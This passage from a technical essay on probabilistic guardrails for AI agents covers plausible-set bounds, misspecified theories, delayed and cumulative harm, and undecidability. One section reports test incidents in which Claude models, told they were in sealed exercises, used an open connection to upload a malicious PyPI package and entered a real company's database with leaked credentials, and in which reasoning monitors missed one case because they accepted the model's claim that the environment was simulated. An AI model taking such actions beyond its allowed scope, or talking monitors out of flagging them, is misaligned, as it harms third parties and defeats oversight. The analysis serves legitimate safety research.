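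The theorem gives no value for N. Bengio and colleagues note that each observation raises the log-odds of the true theory against a rival by a fixed amount, on average. This amount, called the *relative entropy* or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the rival predicts data that the true theory generates. If an operation fails 1% of the time and a rival theory predicts 0.1%, the relative entropy is about 0.014. A rival that starts out a thousand times as probable as the true theory is then no longer more probable after about 490 observations.

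The company cannot tell when it has passed N, because it doesn't know which theory is true. Suppose "unsafe links" is true, but on the evidence so far its probability is only 1%, compared with 60% for "copies" and 39% for "safe links". The products are 0.005 for "unsafe links", 0.006 for "copies" and 0.0078 for "safe links", so the rule picks "safe links" and gives a risk of 2% for a deletion whose real risk is 50%.

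Independent observations are also hard to get. A company could run one fixed agent many times and sample its logs at random, but a deployed agent chooses each action based on the previous one, and the company may update the agent over time.

### When they are not

For observations that depend on one another, Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, the probability it had before any evidence. The developer chooses δ, which is a small number.

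The proof tracks a quantity W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory, so it grows when the evidence is misleading. Suppose a coin is fair, the only rival theory is that it lands heads 90% of the time, and both theories start at 50%. W starts at 2. If the next toss is heads, the posterior of the true theory falls to 0.357 and W rises to 2.8. If it is tails, the posterior rises to 0.833 and W falls to 1.2. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value of W is still 2. In general, W never rises on average when the true theory generates the data, even if each observation depends on all earlier ones.

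Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, covers any nonnegative quantity with this property: the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If a share had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, a buyer could expect to make money by waiting for the rise, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. W starts at 1/prior, so setting λ to 1/(δ × prior) gives

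P(W ever reaches λ) ≤ (1/prior) / λ = δ.

Getting from there to a bound on harm takes two short steps. The running total in the definition of the plausible set never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory therefore stays in the set at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does,

true risk ≤ the highest P(H | context, action, theory) in the plausible set.

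This is Proposition 4.5. Without the plausible set, the same reasoning limits the risk only to the highest product of posterior and harm, divided by δ times the prior on the truth. For the folder, with δ at 0.05 and a prior of 0.001, that limit is 0.05 / 0.00005, or 1,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

Unlike the conformal methods, which require exchangeable data, this guarantee holds even when the agent's behavior changes, and it covers all actions at all steps simultaneously. But δ is the probability that misleading evidence causes the predictor to exclude the true theory, in which case the guardrail may be wrong about many actions at once. The probability that a particular action is both allowed and harmful is at most C + δ. If C is 1% and δ is 5%, this bound is 6%, mostly because of δ.

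The general result about the posterior is close to the best possible. Bengio and colleagues show this with a case involving two theories. The first observation has probability δ under the true theory and probability 1 under its rival, and the two theories agree about everything afterward. If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.001 and δ is 0.05, there is a 5% chance that this observation occurs, in which case the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.00005 and stays there.

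### How small α has to be

If δ is 0.05 and the true theory has a prior of 0.001, α has to be below 0.00005. The values of α in the folder example were at least a thousand times larger. Even if the three theories in that example had started with equal priors, the bound would be guaranteed with a probability of less than 40% for an α of 0.2, and less than 85% for an α of 0.05.

A tiny α need not make a guardrail overly cautious, provided the data can separate the theories. If a false theory starts out as probable as the true one, and the relative entropy is 0.014 per observation, reducing the false theory's probability to 0.00005 takes about 700 observations, and reducing it to 10⁻¹⁴ takes only about 2,300.

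*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the plausible set and tested it with an α of 10⁻¹⁴. The test program learns to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients by copying a human consultant, and it considers about half a million theories of how the consultant chooses. It acts only as far as all the plausible theories agree that the consultant might act that way, and otherwise asks the consultant. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. In this example, any two theories that disagree about a client predict different frequencies of recommendations, so every false theory can eventually be detected.

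An open-ended set of theories is much harder to handle. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the developer's estimate of the true theory's prior. A common prior gives a theory that takes L bits to write down a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler theories get higher priors. A prior of 0.001 corresponds to about 10 bits. A theory that takes 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence in ordinary computer text, has a prior of around 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be even smaller.

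At that level, the plausible set can include some very strange theories. For example, a theory could copy the true one but add that, from midnight tonight, every deletion will destroy the server. If the exception takes k extra bits, this theory starts with 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of the true one and keeps that ratio until midnight, because both make the same predictions until then. Once the true theory has nearly all of the posterior, the altered theory stays in the plausible set whenever k is no more than about L + 4, where L is the true theory's length in bits and δ is 0.05. The set therefore includes a theory for any exception shorter than the true theory. For nearly every harmless action, there is a short exception under which that action causes harm, so a guardrail that keeps the full guarantee under such a prior will block nearly everything.

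Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. They leave open how to limit this, but suggest demonstrations by a human mentor as one possibility. A developer can raise α to get a usable guardrail, but then loses the guarantee.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated *bandit*, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each of the 10 arms has a known list of ten zeros and ones. An arm's average reward is the number of places in which both its list and a single hidden list of the same length have a one. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all are equally probable at the start.

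If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the level at the average reward that the best arm can be expected to have, and an arm with exactly that average explodes half the time. The agent prefers arms that it expects to pay well, so its goal conflicts with its safety, much as profit can conflict with safety in a business. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. Over 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and several values of C, the results were roughly as follows:

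| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat that knows the hidden list | Near zero at low C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over theories | None at low C, many at higher C | Generally lower than with the cheat |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Many, because it rarely rejects an arm | High, until early deaths cut it short |
| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more | Similar to the average, sometimes less |
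| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Weighted-worst rule | Few | Low |

Even with the cheat, the agent often dies at C = 0.1, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The weighted-worst rule has no guarantee here, because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards and different hidden lists can imply the same rewards. But it was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low α.

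For the plausible set's guarantee to hold with 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At values this small, the guardrail rejects almost every arm. At moderate values of α, the plausible set is not clearly better than the plain average, which is simpler to compute.

In a separate run of 10,000 episodes, the agent chose arms at random, with no rejections or explosions, and the researchers checked how often the reported risk was at least the true risk. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative, and so guarantees nothing, once α passes 0.001. For large α, the actual frequency was much higher than this bound. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave too low an estimate, so the overestimates came mostly from safer arms. This is probably because dangerous arms have unusually high rewards. The typical arm has an average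 reward of 2.5, well below that of an arm that explodes half the time, and under most theories an unusual arm looks more ordinary than it is until the evidence is strong. A developer who looked only at how often the limit held would overrate this guardrail, as with a predictor that is calibrated on average but wrong about deletions.

The game is easier than any real use because the true hidden list is always among the 1,024 theories and a computer can calculate the posterior exactly after every step.

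### When the true theory is missing

Bengio and colleagues also show that without realizability, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a predictor considers only two theories of a coin, that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 70% theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same number. The logarithm of the odds therefore wanders at random, ranging further as tosses accumulate. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 heads or tails is typical, which puts the odds at more than 10³⁶ to 1 for one of the theories. With more tosses, the odds will eventually favor the other theory just as strongly.

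Suppose heads represents harm. Whenever tails has come up much more often than heads, only the theory that gives heads a 30% chance is plausible, so both cautious rules give a risk of 30% when the true risk is 50%. The bound is then false, even though the predictor has 10,000 observations and its output shows no sign of uncertainty.

The fair coin has a prior of zero because it is not among the predictor's theories. If the theories include every bias between 0 and 1, each exact value usually has a prior of zero too, because there are uncountably many of them. No α is then small enough, since δ times zero is zero. The theorems therefore require a countable collection of theories, meaning one that could be put in a numbered list. A developer could round the bias to the nearest 0.001, which gives each value a prior of about 0.001 and again requires α to be below 0.00005, but the list would then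 omit a coin with a bias of 0.5004. Cohen and colleagues point out that computer programs are countable, so the requirement is not very restrictive in theory. For some families of theories with continuous parameters, statisticians have proved that the posterior converges to the truth, though this does not give the same bound on harm.

For an agent in the real world, the larger problem is that the true theory may be too big to include. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers reasoners that are part of the world they reason about and observes that the standard results need a reasoner much bigger than its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every environment whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. AIXI itself is too powerful to belong to that class, so if its environment contains another AIXI,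 the true environment is missing from its theories, and proofs that assume it is included no longer apply. A guardrail is in a similar position when the agent it checks is at least as complex as the predictor.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls realizability "implausible for open-ended deployment" for much the same reason. It belongs to a line of work that replaces exact theories with imprecise ones, which leave some probabilities open. Each action is then judged by the worst case the theory allows. For example, a theory that puts a coin's chance of heads between 30% and 70% fits a fair coin. Developers don't have to specify exact probabilities, but they still have to make the ranges wide enough to include the true ones.

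Newer safeguards also assume that the true model is among the candidates. *CIVeX* (2026) describes a verifier that checks the actions of language agents against several candidate causal graphs (diagrams of what affects what). It lets an action run only if a cautious estimate of the benefit is at least zero under every graph. The safety bound holds only if the true graph is on the list, but adding wrong graphs does not weaken it, because an action must pass under every graph.

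*Embedded Agency* notes that a Bayesian predictor's total loss is limited even without realizability, that is, when all its theories are wrong. If its loss on each outcome is −ln of the probability it gave that outcome, its total loss exceeds the best theory's by at most ln(1/prior), where the prior is the probability it initially gave that theory. For a prior of 0.001, the excess is at most 6.9 over all its predictions. This limit is excellent for forecasting the weather, but a single disaster that the predictor rated at 0.1% also adds 6.9 to its loss, so the predictor can stay within the limit and still miss a disaster that the best theory predicted.

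### The closest available theory

One reply to the missing-theory problem is that the posterior will converge on the best substitute. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, their convergence result still holds if the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth replace the true theory. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a result of this kind for very general models. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states it for a discrete list of theories, on the condition that one theory is closer to the truth than all the others. The fair coin fails this condition because the 70% and 30% theories are equally far from 50%. If the coin instead landed heads 48% of the time, the posterior would settle on the 30% theory and the predictor would permanently understate the risk.

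Convergence can also fail for less obvious reasons. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where convergence needs more than the usual assumption that the prior gives some weight to theories near the closest one. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* gives classification problems where Bayesian inference goes wrong even with a countable set of theories, and notes that Bayesian inference was not designed to work with a wrong model.

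Even when convergence works perfectly, a guardrail's posterior may settle on a theory that is very inaccurate about harm. The posterior settles on the theory closest to the truth in relative entropy, which measures how well a theory predicts the observations as a whole. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) points out that this theory is the same whatever quantity the user cares about.

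Suppose a company has only two theories of its file server, both wrong and equally probable at the start. The "link-blind" theory is exactly right about file reads but gives a 0.1% chance of loss when the agent deletes a folder with links, whereas the real figure is 80%. The "link-aware" theory is right about links but predicts that 1.5% of reads fail, when in fact 1% do. If one event in 100,000 is the deletion of a folder with links and the rest are reads, the relative entropies per event are

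link-blind: 5.03 / 100,000 ≈ 0.00005

link-aware: ≈ 0.00096.

The link-blind theory is closer to the truth by a factor of about 19, so the posterior settles on it. With α at 0.00005, the link-aware theory drops out of the plausible set after roughly 10,000 events, probably long before anyone deletes a folder with links. If the first such deletion comes after 100,000 events and destroys live files, it multiplies the odds of the link-aware theory by 800. But those odds will already have fallen below 10⁻⁴⁰, so the predictor will still rate the next such deletion at 0.1%.

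A theory that combined the correct halves of both would solve this, but the company might not notice that it needs one. Its engineers could see that a loss is suspicious if the predictor had given it a probability of 0.1%, and statisticians have formal tests that can establish that a model is wrong. But as *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) observes, passing such a test can never make anyone sure that a model is right.

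### Programs of unlimited length

Bengio and colleagues defend realizability in their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI by making the collection of theories enormous. The predictor's theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. They can therefore express every known scientific model, according to the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted view that a program can carry out any calculation that follows definite rules. A theory's prior probability shrinks exponentially with its length, so simpler theories still start out more probable.

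This answers examples like the coin well, because a language that rich can describe a fair coin, a coin with a bias of 0.5004 and a file server with links. It is less convincing as an argument that the truth is included. The paper counts a theory as correct only if it reproduces the true probabilities of everything the predictor models, and no known scientific model does this for a company's servers, staff and customers. In his earlier essay, Bengio wrote more cautiously that the theories would include a correct one "or at least the best hypothesis that a human could conceive". The bounds on harm apply only if a correct theory is included. Without one, the posterior converges only to the closest available theory, even for independent data.

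Longer theories also bring back the problem of α. A language that can express everything can also express every exception that starts at midnight, and the longer the true theory is, the more of these exceptions a guardrail with a full guarantee has to account for. A more expressive language therefore makes the assumption easier to believe but the bound less useful.

The safety theorem in the 2026 paper concerns how far a trained predictor might deviate from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues do not try to bound the true risk. They acknowledge that the posterior itself can be wrong if the model, the data or the prior is poor, and that their theorems do not establish whether it accounts for the relevant dangers.

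### The cost of computing the posterior

This approach assumes that someone can calculate the posterior. One of Bengio's colleagues, introducing the 2024 version of the paper online, expected readers to object that getting a Bayesian oracle that can do this is the hard part, and he agreed. He described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

In the bandit example, the number of theories doubles with each hidden digit. A computer has to update 1,024 theories after each observation if there are ten digits, about a billion if there are 30, and about 10³⁰ if there are 100. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose *amortized inference*, which means training a neural network in advance to estimate posterior probabilities so that it can answer quickly at run time. Bengio considers it good news that these estimates can approach the exact posterior as computing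 power grows, without requiring unlimited data. If so, more computing power would make the guardrail safer as well as making the agent more capable.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the average. A predictor can estimate an average from a modest sample of theories, but the bound depends on the most pessimistic plausible theory, which may be very improbable. A theory with a posterior of 0.00005 turns up on average once in 20,000 random draws, and it takes about 60,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it. For each proposed action, the guardrail would need to search specifically for plausible theories that predict harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network for this too, but leave open how to do it efficiently.

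Small errors in the posterior can also have large effects. Suppose a network estimates the posterior of "unsafe links" at 0.04 when the exact value is 0.1, and scales up the other two theories to match. The average risk falls from 6.2% to 3.3%. But with α at 0.05, "unsafe links" drops out of the plausible set, so the reported limit falls from 50% to 2%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to the exact posterior. A developer could lower α to leave a margin for error, but would need to know how large the error might be. Lowering α would also make the guardrail more cautious about everything.

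To reduce the computation, the 2026 design adds an *Explainer*, a second trained component that suggests a few statements relevant to a question, such as whether the folder contains links. The predictor estimates how probable each statement is and averages over several such sets. Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins and refusing to answer when the approximation error is large, but leave measuring that error to future work. They also prove that confident false answers become rare with enough training, if the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions it receives in use. After any finite amount of training, the predictor may still answer some questions overconfidently.

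Another possibility is to derive bounds from partial explanations instead of complete theories, as Bengio and colleagues hope to do. People who consider a risky decision usually reason this way. They think of a few specific things that could go wrong, such as "the folder might contain a link, and the backup might have failed", without a theory of the rest of the world. Using partial explanations would save computation and might also remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything, but Bengio and colleagues have not yet proved such a bound.

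## Why some harms cannot be foreseen from a single action

A guardrail predictor has to judge an action before its outcome is known. The formula that Bengio and colleagues give for the probability of harm adds up the situations that could come immediately after the action. Suppose someone asks an agent on a company's file server to free disk space, and it proposes keeping backups for 7 days instead of 90. No live file disappears that day or the next. Three weeks later, an employee notices that a spreadsheet has been corrupted for two weeks, and no good copy remains.

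If H covers only the next situation, the predictor will correctly rate the change as harmless. If the developer instead lets H cover everything within a year, the predictor has to forecast how often files go bad, how soon employees notice, and whether somebody restores the old setting in the meantime. Most of that has little to do with the command it is judging.

Delayed harm also distorts the data that predictors learn from. Suppose the harm from some kind of action takes 90 days on average to appear, with exponentially distributed delays, and the developer labels each action as harmful or harmless after 30 days. By then only 1 − e^(−30/90), or about 28%, of the harmful actions have caused visible harm. A predictor that is perfectly calibrated against these labels understates the risk by a factor of 3.5. Conformal risk control also understates the risk when it sets a threshold from these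 labels, because the developer counts harm that has not yet appeared as zero. Waiting a year would catch 98% of the harm, but the labels would then describe the agent as it was a year earlier.

### Facts the predictor cannot see

A predictor's context may leave out an important fact or get it wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The model's task in each test was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

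Suppose a guardrail predictor has the same instructions, and such instructions are wrong in one test out of 1,000. Suppose also that an attack does harm 90% of the time if the target is real and never if it is simulated. The estimated risk is 0.09%, so with C at 1% the attack runs. The estimate is well calibrated over many tests, but in the one test with an open connection, the guardrail will keep approving attacks until something in the context reveals the mistake.

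The plausible-set rule would have been safer here. With α below 0.001, it keeps the theory that the connection is real and reports a risk of 90%. But it would also block every attack in the 999 tests that were set up properly, which would make the tests pointless.

In the actual incidents, there was plenty of evidence of the mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet after about 30 actions. It then spent more than 1,000 actions getting an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, so that it could upload a malicious package for its fictional target to install. Those actions included looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked its owner's credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

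Anthropic later showed the outputs that the model had received from other systems, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs only about 1% of the time.

A predictor that updated properly would have changed its estimate quickly. If each realistic output is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, and the outputs are independent, seven of them raise the probability of a real connection from 0.1% to 69%. But how much each output shifts the estimate depends on what kind of simulation the predictor is considering. Another model in the incidents, an internal research model, concluded that it was working in a full replica of the internet. A perfect replica would produce the same outputs as the real internet, so no output can shift the odds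 between them. A predictor can dismiss the replica only by giving it a low prior, because hardly anyone would build one for a test.

A guardrail that reads an agent's reasoning may repeat the agent's mistakes. Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that review a model's reasoning afterward for sabotage and recklessness caught two of the incidents but missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the argument that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior.

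Often the best remedy is to get the missing fact from another source. An engineer could have inspected the network settings. Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 run with one added line stating that the host was live on the public internet. In these replays, the model never went ahead with the upload by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do it.

### What the agent does next

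Suppose the agent on the file server asks to read a configuration file that contains the password to the live database. Reading the file damages nothing, but the agent might later use the password to change live data. If the chance of that is 2%, and half of such changes cause a loss, reading the file carries a 1% risk of loss.

The shields that Jansen and colleagues built would put this risk at zero, because they calculate risk as if the program will act as safely as possible from then on. That is reasonable if the guardrail will check every later action too. For example, a guardrail that stops 99% of the harmful changes reduces the risk from 1% to 0.01%. The assumption fails when the guardrail can't stop what happens after an action. Once the malicious package was on PyPI, other people's machines ran the code, and no check on the agent could stop them. The same is true of a job that the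 agent schedules to run overnight outside the guardrail. For actions like these, the predictor has to predict all the later consequences before the agent acts.

To foresee harms that a single action does not reveal, a guardrail predictor needs a forecast of the agent's behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can infer from an agent's past behavior about its choices in a new environment. The paper assumes, in the observer's favor, that the agent always picks the option it expects to score highest, that the observer can see the scores, and that the agent knows exactly what each option does in the familiar environment. But the observer does not know the agent's world model, so the observer can rule out an option only if some alternative has a higher expected score under every world model that fits the past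 data.

In their main example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments A and B without knowing anything about the individual patient. In the past data, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Treatment A works for all of these patients, and B works for half. The system will now treat people who take a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure in that range. Which treatment will it prefer?

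For the 40% of patients who were already in the range, the data give the answer. They contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to A's advantage, meaning the difference between the two success rates. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond with their blood pressure in the range. In one extreme world model, all of them recover only with A, and in the opposite extreme, only with B. The system may therefore believe that A's advantage is anything from

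0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Since the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that match the past data exactly but lead to opposite choices. Under one, A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. Under the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%.

The same calculation gives a general lower limit for this simple case:

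A's advantage ≥ P(in range and recovers | A) + P(in range and does not recover | B) − 1.

Assuming that the treatments don't affect blood pressure, neither probability can exceed the share of patients who were already in the range. The observer can therefore rule out B only if that share was above one half. If the new condition hardly ever occurred in the data, A's advantage could be almost anything from −1 to 1. Someone who has watched an agent only in sealed test environments faces the same uncertainty when the connection turns out to be open.

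The range narrows if the observer has seen the agent in several environments or knows part of the causal structure. Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of past data can rule out any option if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how. Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any event), A's advantage can be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.88.

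These limits apply to what an observer can rule out. A predictor that assigns probabilities to the world models can still estimate, say, an 80% probability that the system will choose A. But where the data don't distinguish between the models, that estimate reflects the predictor's prior. A guardrail can also use evidence that Bellot and colleagues leave out, such as the agent's written reasoning or its internal activity.

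In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio suggests predicting how more capable agents will behave by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. This works well when almost any goal would lead to the same behavior. For example, an agent can rarely finish a task after someone shuts it down, so resistance to shutdown is easy to predict. The method works less well for ordinary choices. The medical system is perfectly rational and its goal is known, yet an observer cannot tell which treatment it will pick.

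Real agents are also less consistent than the ones in the theorems. The internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic replayed the run from intermediate points. In other replays, Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5 which systems the test covered. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was its most recent input, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

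The model's statements about its situation were not a good guide to its actions either. In replays, Anthropic added stronger signs that the network was real just before the model committed to the upload. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

The outcome may also depend on other people. Anthropic believes all 15 machines that installed the package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to inspect them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. If ordinary developers had found it first, the same upload could have done much more damage.

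People may also react to the prediction itself. If the predictor reports a 90% chance that a disk will fail this week, engineers replace the disk and the chance drops to 1%. If it reports 1%, they leave the disk alone and the chance stays at 90%. In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues handle this by looking for a figure that is still accurate once people have seen it. If several figures qualify, ordinary code outside the predictor chooses among them by explicit rules, such as taking the one with the lowest risk of harm. If none qualifies, the code can pick the figure closest to the chance that results from reporting it.

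### Small risks that add up

An agent may take thousands of actions in a day, and a guardrail that keeps each one below a limit can still allow a large total risk. In the exploding bandit game, a 10% risk at each of 25 steps added up to 93%. In general, if each of n steps carries a risk p, the chance of at least one harmful event is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With C at 1%, an agent whose every action is just under the threshold has a 22% chance of doing harm within 25 actions and a 63% chance within 100. To keep the total below 1% over 100 such actions, C would have to be about 0.01%. These figures are upper limits, because most actions carry much less risk than the threshold allows. The limits hold even if the steps depend on one another, as long as each p is the probability of harm at that step given everything that happened before it.

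Steps that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a folder, turns on link sharing for the folder, and then posts the link on a public web page. Each action alone would expose nothing. A predictor that has a record of the first two actions can detect that posting the link would expose the records. It will miss the danger if it evaluates each command separately, or if three agents take one step each and nobody combines their histories.

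Gradual harm is harder to catch because no single step stands out. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that influences its users over many conversations until some suffer severe mental harm. In their example, the guardrail wrongly judges each reply safe. But if each reply adds only a tiny risk, a guardrail that estimates each risk correctly may also approve every reply.

### Limiting each release and the whole deployment

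The 2026 Scientist AI design limits how much each released output may raise the risk. The predictor estimates the probability of H twice, once on the assumption that the system releases the output and once on the assumption that it withholds it. The guardrail then compares the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). It withholds the output if

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ g.

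A rise of 0.1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.105. The rule measures only the risk that the output adds, so a danger the system cannot influence doesn't count against the output. For small risks, the rule is much stricter than a fixed threshold. An output that raises the risk from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69 to the log-odds, so a guardrail that limits the rise to g = 0.1 blocks it, while one that limits the total risk to C = 1% lets it through. For large risks, the rule can be more lenient, since a rise from 50% to 52% adds only 0.08. The rule also assumes that withholding the output is safe, which is not always true.

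The design rounds any probability below a small constant ε up to ε to keep the log-odds finite. If ε is 0.001, an output that raises the risk from one in a million to one in 2,000 counts as adding no risk. The developer therefore has to set ε well below any risk that matters.

Suppose the risk of H starts at one in a million, and each release raises the log-odds by just under 0.1. If these increases are additive, 100 releases multiply the odds by almost e^10, or about 22,000.

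| Releases | Total rise in log-odds | Risk of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.015% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 150 | 15 | 77% |
| 200 | 20 | 99.8% |

All 200 releases pass the test, even if the predictor makes no mistakes. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the whole deployment. It limits the difference between the log-odds of H when the guarded system runs as planned and when it withholds everything. With A_safe at 1, the deployment may multiply the odds of harm by at most 2.7.

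Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that keeping every release below g does not guarantee that the total stays below A_safe. Developers have to check or assume the total limit for the particular harm and deployment, and separately establish how the effects of single releases combine.

Adding up the increases in risk from individual releases can give a badly wrong total. The rule evaluates each release on the assumption that the system handles all other queries as usual. Suppose two answers would each reveal the same password, and the system would usually release both. The guardrail then calculates that each answer adds no risk, because the other would reveal the password anyway. It allows both answers, and the password is revealed.

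If a developer can prove that the total never exceeds the sum, and the number of releases is fixed, the developer can divide the budget evenly among them. If A_safe is 1 and there are 100 releases, g is 0.01. For the company's agents, which take 10 million actions, g would be one in 10 million, which is probably far too small for any predictor to estimate.

Another possibility is to keep a running total of the estimated rise from each release. This would waste less of the budget, because harmless releases would use almost none of it, but small errors accumulate here too. If the estimates are too low by one millionth on average, then after 10 million actions the total is too low by 10, which is the difference between a risk of one in a million and a risk of 2%.

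An ordinary threshold on the level of risk would help against gradual increases. With C at 1%, the guardrail would block the 93rd release in the table's example. By then the earlier releases would already have raised the risk to almost 1%, and the block would not undo that. If the risk stayed at that level, the guardrail would soon block nearly everything, including outputs that add no risk.

### What computability theory rules out

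Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out reliable safety checks altogether. They usually start from Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does, such as "never deletes a live file". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with an imaginary verifier that always correctly predicts what an AI system will do. A programmer could write a system that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. The verifier would be wrong about that system, so no such verifier can exist.

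The theorem rules out a method that decides the question correctly for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that it may still be possible to decide it for a particular program. The theorem also assumes that the verifier must always give the right answer, whereas a guardrail may refuse whenever it is unsure. A guardrail that refuses everything never approves a harmful program. But it follows from the theorem that any guardrail that always reaches a decision and never approves a harmful program must refuse some harmless ones. The theorem does not show how many. They might be programs that nobody would ever write, or they might include much of the agent's ordinary work.

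Melo and colleagues propose something close to a guardrail. If a model always finishes its computation, a checker can examine each output and replace any that fails its standard with one that passes. This guarantees that every output meets the standard, without anyone having to prove anything about the model. They note that the guarantee can fail when the model runs in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end and the checker's standard applies only to single outputs. A limit on the number of steps ensures that the agent stops, but a series of approved steps may still be harmful as a whole.

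Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI systems to finite computations solves less than Melo and colleagues suggest. The restriction makes it possible in principle to check one fixed system exactly, though the check may be impossibly slow, and it gives no guarantee about what the system will become if it rewrites its own code. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier of general AI can be infallible, able to certify every safe system, and fast enough to use all at once.

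A guardrail that refuses any action it cannot confirm is safe does not have to certify every safe system, so this result does not rule it out. It can treat a change to the agent's own code like any other action and refuse it when its effects are unclear, though the agent may then have to forgo many useful improvements. The objection about self-modification matters much less for an agent that cannot rewrite itself and changes only when its developers update it.

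Limited computing time is a more practical problem than undecidability. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some AI systems can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

A similar difficulty could arise even if the agent does not intend to deceive. Suppose it proposes a script that performs a week-long calculation and then deletes one of two folders, depending on the result. If only one of the folders is safe to delete, a guardrail with a minute to decide cannot know whether the script will delete that one. It could refuse the script and let the agent run only the calculation. A week later, when the agent proposes the deletion as a separate action, the guardrail can see which folder it would delete.

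## Specifying what counts as harm

H covers only what somebody wrote down. For any action,

total risk = P(H) + P(harm outside H),

where "harm outside H" means an outcome that people would object to but that the specification doesn't forbid. The blocking threshold limits only P(H), and a better estimate of P(H) leaves the other term as it was.

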